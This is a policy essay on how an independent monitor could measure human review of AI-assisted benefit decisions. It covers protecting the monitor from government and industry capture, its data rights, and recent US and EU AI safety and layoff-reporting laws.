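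The monitor would announce any change of definition a year ahead and publish the old and new series together for two years. If the old definition gives 5 percent and the new one 96 percent for the same year, readers can see that the difference comes from the definition and not from a change in staff behaviour. This would duplicate some work and delay improvements. A government could avoid the rule by pushing for the loose definition before the first report, when no old series exists. The agency could also end the old series by deleting the field in its software that separates individual from bulk approvals.

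Staff could also technically meet the definition by opening each file for five seconds and choosing a reason from a menu. The monitor could detect this by planting wrong recommendations, as in the medical scan example, but the test would take some of the caseworkers' time.

A release calendar is easy to set up, but it puts pressure on the monitor to publish before it has solved a problem with the data. The rule should therefore allow a postponement with a public explanation. Because a calendar covers only promised publications, the monitor should also register each study when it begins, as leading medical journals require for clinical trials. Anyone could then see if it abandoned a study of benefit decisions. The monitor could still avoid trouble by never starting such a study, or by registering a question so vague that any result would answer it.

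The right to data needs two parts, a duty to keep records and a duty to hand them over. For the benefits agency, five fields per decision would be enough:

- the date
- the type of benefit
- whether approval was individual or in bulk
- how long the file was open
- whether the outcome changed

The agency's software probably stores most of this already, so the main expense would be extracting it and keeping it secure. AI companies would have to spend more because their logs mix useful records with confidential conversations.

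An agency could evade the duty by hiring a contractor that makes the decisions and treats the log as its own property. It could also send the records late or in an unusable form. The law would have to cover contractors, set a deadline and let inspectors see the original system. Eurostat gained a similar inspection power after the Greek scandal. A New York law of December 2025 aims to make public bodies, from police forces to school districts, disclose details of their AI use (Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025)), but an agency that writes its own disclosure can still describe bulk approval as review.

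### Money, people and a second producer

A second producer in another country could publish the 5 percent figure even if the government took over the first. This is an inference from Argentina, where foreign-based price indexes survived the fines on local forecasters. The second producer would cost less than a full copy of the monitor if it only recalculated the main figures and checked a sample. Recalculation would expose a changed formula, but detecting false records would require independent evidence, such as interviews with caseworkers.

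The government could cite privacy to stop the data from leaving the country. That argument is weaker because the five fields contain no claimants' names, though in a small office they could reveal how fast a particular caseworker works. Governments can also pressure foreigners, as the US did with its visa bans on researchers. If both producers use the same company's AI model to classify records, the company could disrupt both at once.

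Under New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, the largest developers of the most capable models will fund the state office that oversees them through a shared levy, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The levy keeps the office from depending entirely on the annual budget, but the office will depend on two or three companies if they supply most of the money. An inference from this is that an AI monitor would be safer if developers paid the levy into the treasury and a separate five-year law set the monitor's budget. This arrangement would also make a bad monitor harder to defund.

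With 3 percent inflation, a fixed budget buys about 11 percent less in the fifth year than in the first. A general hiring freeze can leave the monitor with money it may not spend on staff. A politically loyal head can also refuse the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the central bank without a yearly vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment.

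Appointments to an AI monitor matter as much as its funding. Suppose a five-member board chooses the monitor's head. The governing party, the opposition, the national audit office, a professional society of statisticians and the government each name one member, and the members serve staggered six-year terms. No single authority can then fill a majority of seats. However, decisions would be slower, and members might act as delegates of whoever chose them. A government can also leave seats empty until the board lacks a quorum, so members should stay until their successors arrive.

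US law limits the powers of a monitor whose members are chosen by Congress. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that commissioners appointed by leaders of Congress could gather and publish information but could not enforce the law. If a company withheld its records, the monitor would therefore have to ask a congressional committee to subpoena them or another agency to sue.

The proposal for a fund to pay statisticians' legal costs is inferred from Greece, where Andreas Georgiou's cases lasted about 15 years. The fund should pay from the first summons, continue after a statistician leaves office, and answer to someone other than the minister. Its cost is hard to predict. It could also pay to defend someone who did falsify figures, though the law could require repayment after a final conviction for falsification. An opponent can get around the fund by accusing a statistician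 of something unrelated to work, such as mortgage fraud. Even when the fund pays, a statistician can still lose years to court cases.

### Safety laws in California, New York and the EU

None of the main new laws on advanced AI would give a monitor access to the benefits agency's records. They mostly cover dangerous models, while separate laws and bills cover layoffs. The table gives the status of each law or bill and the date of that status.

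| Law or bill | Status | What companies must or would report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, catastrophic risks and serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar matters, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission able to enforce since 2 August 2026 | Documents and information needed to check compliance |
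| California SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | AI's part in mass layoffs |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned on 4 September | AI's effect on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks |
| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses by June 2026 | AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining |
| US AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026 | AI's part in mass layoffs; other data voluntarily |

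Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report before they release a new model. They send risk assessments and reports of serious incidents to the state's emergency services office (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a slow transfer of benefit decisions to software does not qualify.

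Much of what the state receives also stays secret. The bill digest on CalMatters lists exemptions from California's public records law for incident reports, risk assessments and employees' disclosures. The exemptions protect trade secrets and the people who come forward, but they also prevent an outside monitor from checking the state's account against the original reports.

SB 53's whistleblower rules require large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channels and the duty to tell employees about their rights but finds the protection inadequate. The special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who revealed that a benefits agency approved decisions in bulk would probably need protection under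 another law.

California's general whistleblower law also has gaps. It protects reports of illegal conduct but not of legal conduct that endangers the public, and it covers employees but not contractors, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. AI companies often use contractors to test their models. New York's general law is broader on both points, which partly makes up for a gap in the RAISE Act. The final version of that act dropped its own whistleblower protections, as MultiState reports, and an earlier amendment had already removed a requirement for outside audits.

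Regulation could make the RAISE Act more useful. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The department also has broad enforcement powers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)) and may consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask developers how customers use their models to make decisions, though a company could object that this goes beyond the law's purpose.

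The EU has the strongest power to demand data. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require information, examine models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the office's measures escalate, starting with a request for information.

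Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request information it needs to assess whether a provider of a general-purpose model complies with the law. A panel of scientific experts can also trigger a request if it needs the information for its own tasks. The stated purposes do not include statistics on society. The benefits agency uses a model developed by someone else, so even a complete file on the developer would not show how many cases the agency's staff examined. The data rights in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act do not apply to the agency either.

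The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which cover public benefits, require organisations that use such systems to assign people to oversee them and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. EU legislators have postponed these duties. Once they apply, the logs could show whether a caseworker opened a file, but only if the system records that. An outside monitor would still need a legal right to see the logs.

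### Laws on AI-related job losses

Employment is important for an AI monitor to track because people have more influence over firms and governments that need their work. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) says policymakers lack reliable data on when and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes.

New York tried a simple remedy in March 2025. It began asking employers on its layoff form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts and, if so, which technology, according to the National Law Review. In about a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that none of the employers listed AI as a reason.

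Employers may have hidden AI's role in layoffs, but the reported zero could also be close to the truth. The New York Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, surveyed businesses in and around the city in August 2025 and found very few AI-related layoffs. Some firms had reduced hiring because of AI, which a layoff form cannot record. This second source helped readers interpret a doubtful official number, although both sources relied on what employers chose to report.

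California's SB 951 requires more detail. It applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The employer must state how many jobs are affected, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The state will publish quarterly summaries. But a company can avoid reporting by attributing the layoff to a reorganisation, or by laying off 49 people when the threshold for a mass layoff is 50 within 30 days. A firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoff to report, and the law covers hiring only through a state study due by January 2028.

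New York's AI Labor Information Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how they use AI and how it affects hiring. One opponent, quoted in The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), argued that AI's effect is hard to define and that the state could run a survey instead. A survey would be cheaper for employers and could reach smaller firms, but employers with something to hide could decline to answer.

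The fines under the New York bill are modest. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* describes penalties of up to $500 a day for a missing report, which the state may waive if the business files within 90 days of a warning. The bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in July (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026), and lawmakers were still urging her to act in early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

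The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced it in 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*, 2025), and a House version followed in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics would collect and publish the data (National Law Review, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025), so the series would depend on an agency whose head the president can dismiss at will.

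The PREPARE Act, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add AI questions to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on their use of AI. Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

Better surveys may not need a new law. In March, a group of senators asked for AI questions in the monthly household survey and the survey of job openings, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told the July hearing that linking firms' answers to their actual hiring and wages would improve the data. This would also help with the problem of New York's empty checkbox, because a company can choose its explanation for a layoff more easily than it can shape its payroll records.

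State AI laws could also lose their force for three years under a draft federal bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's final wording would determine how much of the reporting required by California and New York survives.

### A protected monitor can still be wrong

Protecting a monitor from political pressure protects its mistakes as well as its accurate findings. Suppose 700,000 of the benefit decisions are routine renewals in which nothing about the claimant has changed, and all the examined files are among the other 300,000. Staff then examine about 17 percent of the decisions that require judgement. The agency could fairly argue that the 5 percent figure makes it look careless, but a monitor that nobody can remove might keep reporting that figure for years.

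The remedy is to make criticism easy without giving critics a veto. The monitor could publish both percentages, release the underlying counts and print the agency's reply with the report. Statisticians from other countries could review its methods every few years and publish their objections. The monitor could reject their advice but would have to explain why, so a minister could not use the review to block a figure. These procedures take time, and a determined agency could flood the monitor with objections, so the monitor would need a deadline for replies.

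Capture by AI companies is harder to correct, because a monitor can be free of government control and still serve the companies. It would probably recruit from them, use their models and depend on them for data. Its analysts might avoid findings that would hurt their chances of working there later. Strong job protection would then make it harder to remove analysts who were protecting the companies.

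Campaigners could also capture the monitor. People who already fear a loss of human influence have the most reason to apply for its jobs, and they may prefer whichever definition gives the most alarming result. If the monitor also lobbied for limits on AI, it would be open to the kind of accusation that the Stanford researchers faced.

Disclosure of interests, a ban on selling advice and a waiting period before staff join an AI company would reduce these risks. These rules would also make it harder to hire people whom the companies can pay far more. Fixing definitions before anyone sees the data would make it harder for either side to choose ones that favour it. Hidden conflicts of interest should be grounds for removal, and the full board should decide such cases. These are inferences, mainly from the World Bank's practice of ranking governments while selling them advice.

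### Trade secrets and private data

Companies and claimants have good reasons to worry about a monitor that can demand records. Leaked benefit files could reveal people's illnesses and debts, and leaked logs could show a rival how an AI company's product works. The safest approach is for the monitor to collect less. It can calculate what share of decisions staff examined without names, medical details or model code.

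Privacy is a weak reason to withhold that national figure. Rounding the number of examined files to the nearest 100 would change it by at most 50, or 0.005 percent of all decisions. Publishing results for an office with three caseworkers is riskier, and the monitor might have to combine them with other offices' results. To examine an AI company's conversations, the monitor could send staff to work inside the company's secure systems and take out only totals. The company would then control the room and the computers, so inspectors would need the right to choose the sample.

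Confidentiality would also limit how the monitor could respond to wrongdoing. Under the UN's principles, data about individuals collected for statistics may be used only for statistics. If the monitor found that the agency had unlawfully rejected particular claims, the monitor could publish the number but could not pass the files to a prosecutor. Letting it share the files would help those claimants, but it would also give agencies and companies a stronger reason to hide or destroy records. A separate regulator with its own powers could investigate after the monitor published the total.

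### Measuring without making policy

The monitor should decide what counts as an examined file, how to draw the sample and when to publish. This independence in measurement does not give it authority over policy, so it should not be able to order the agency to examine more files. Raising the share examined from 5 to 20 percent would add 150,000 files a year, which would take about 45 more full-time caseworkers at half an hour a file. An elected government may reasonably prefer to spend the money on benefits.

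This division also makes the monitor easier to defend. A body that could stop an agency from using AI would attract more pressure, and in the United States its appointment and removal rules would face stronger constitutional objections. Opponents could fairly complain that unelected statisticians were setting social policy. If legislators later required that a minimum share of decisions be examined, another body should enforce the requirement, since the monitor would otherwise have an interest in the results of its own measurements.

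Politicians should have some say in what the monitor studies, because public money pays for the work. But if they choose every subject, a government can avoid the 5 percent figure by never commissioning the study that would produce it. The law could let legislators choose most of the subjects and reserve perhaps a tenth of the budget for studies that the monitor chooses itself. The exact share is a matter of judgement, and no case has tested it.
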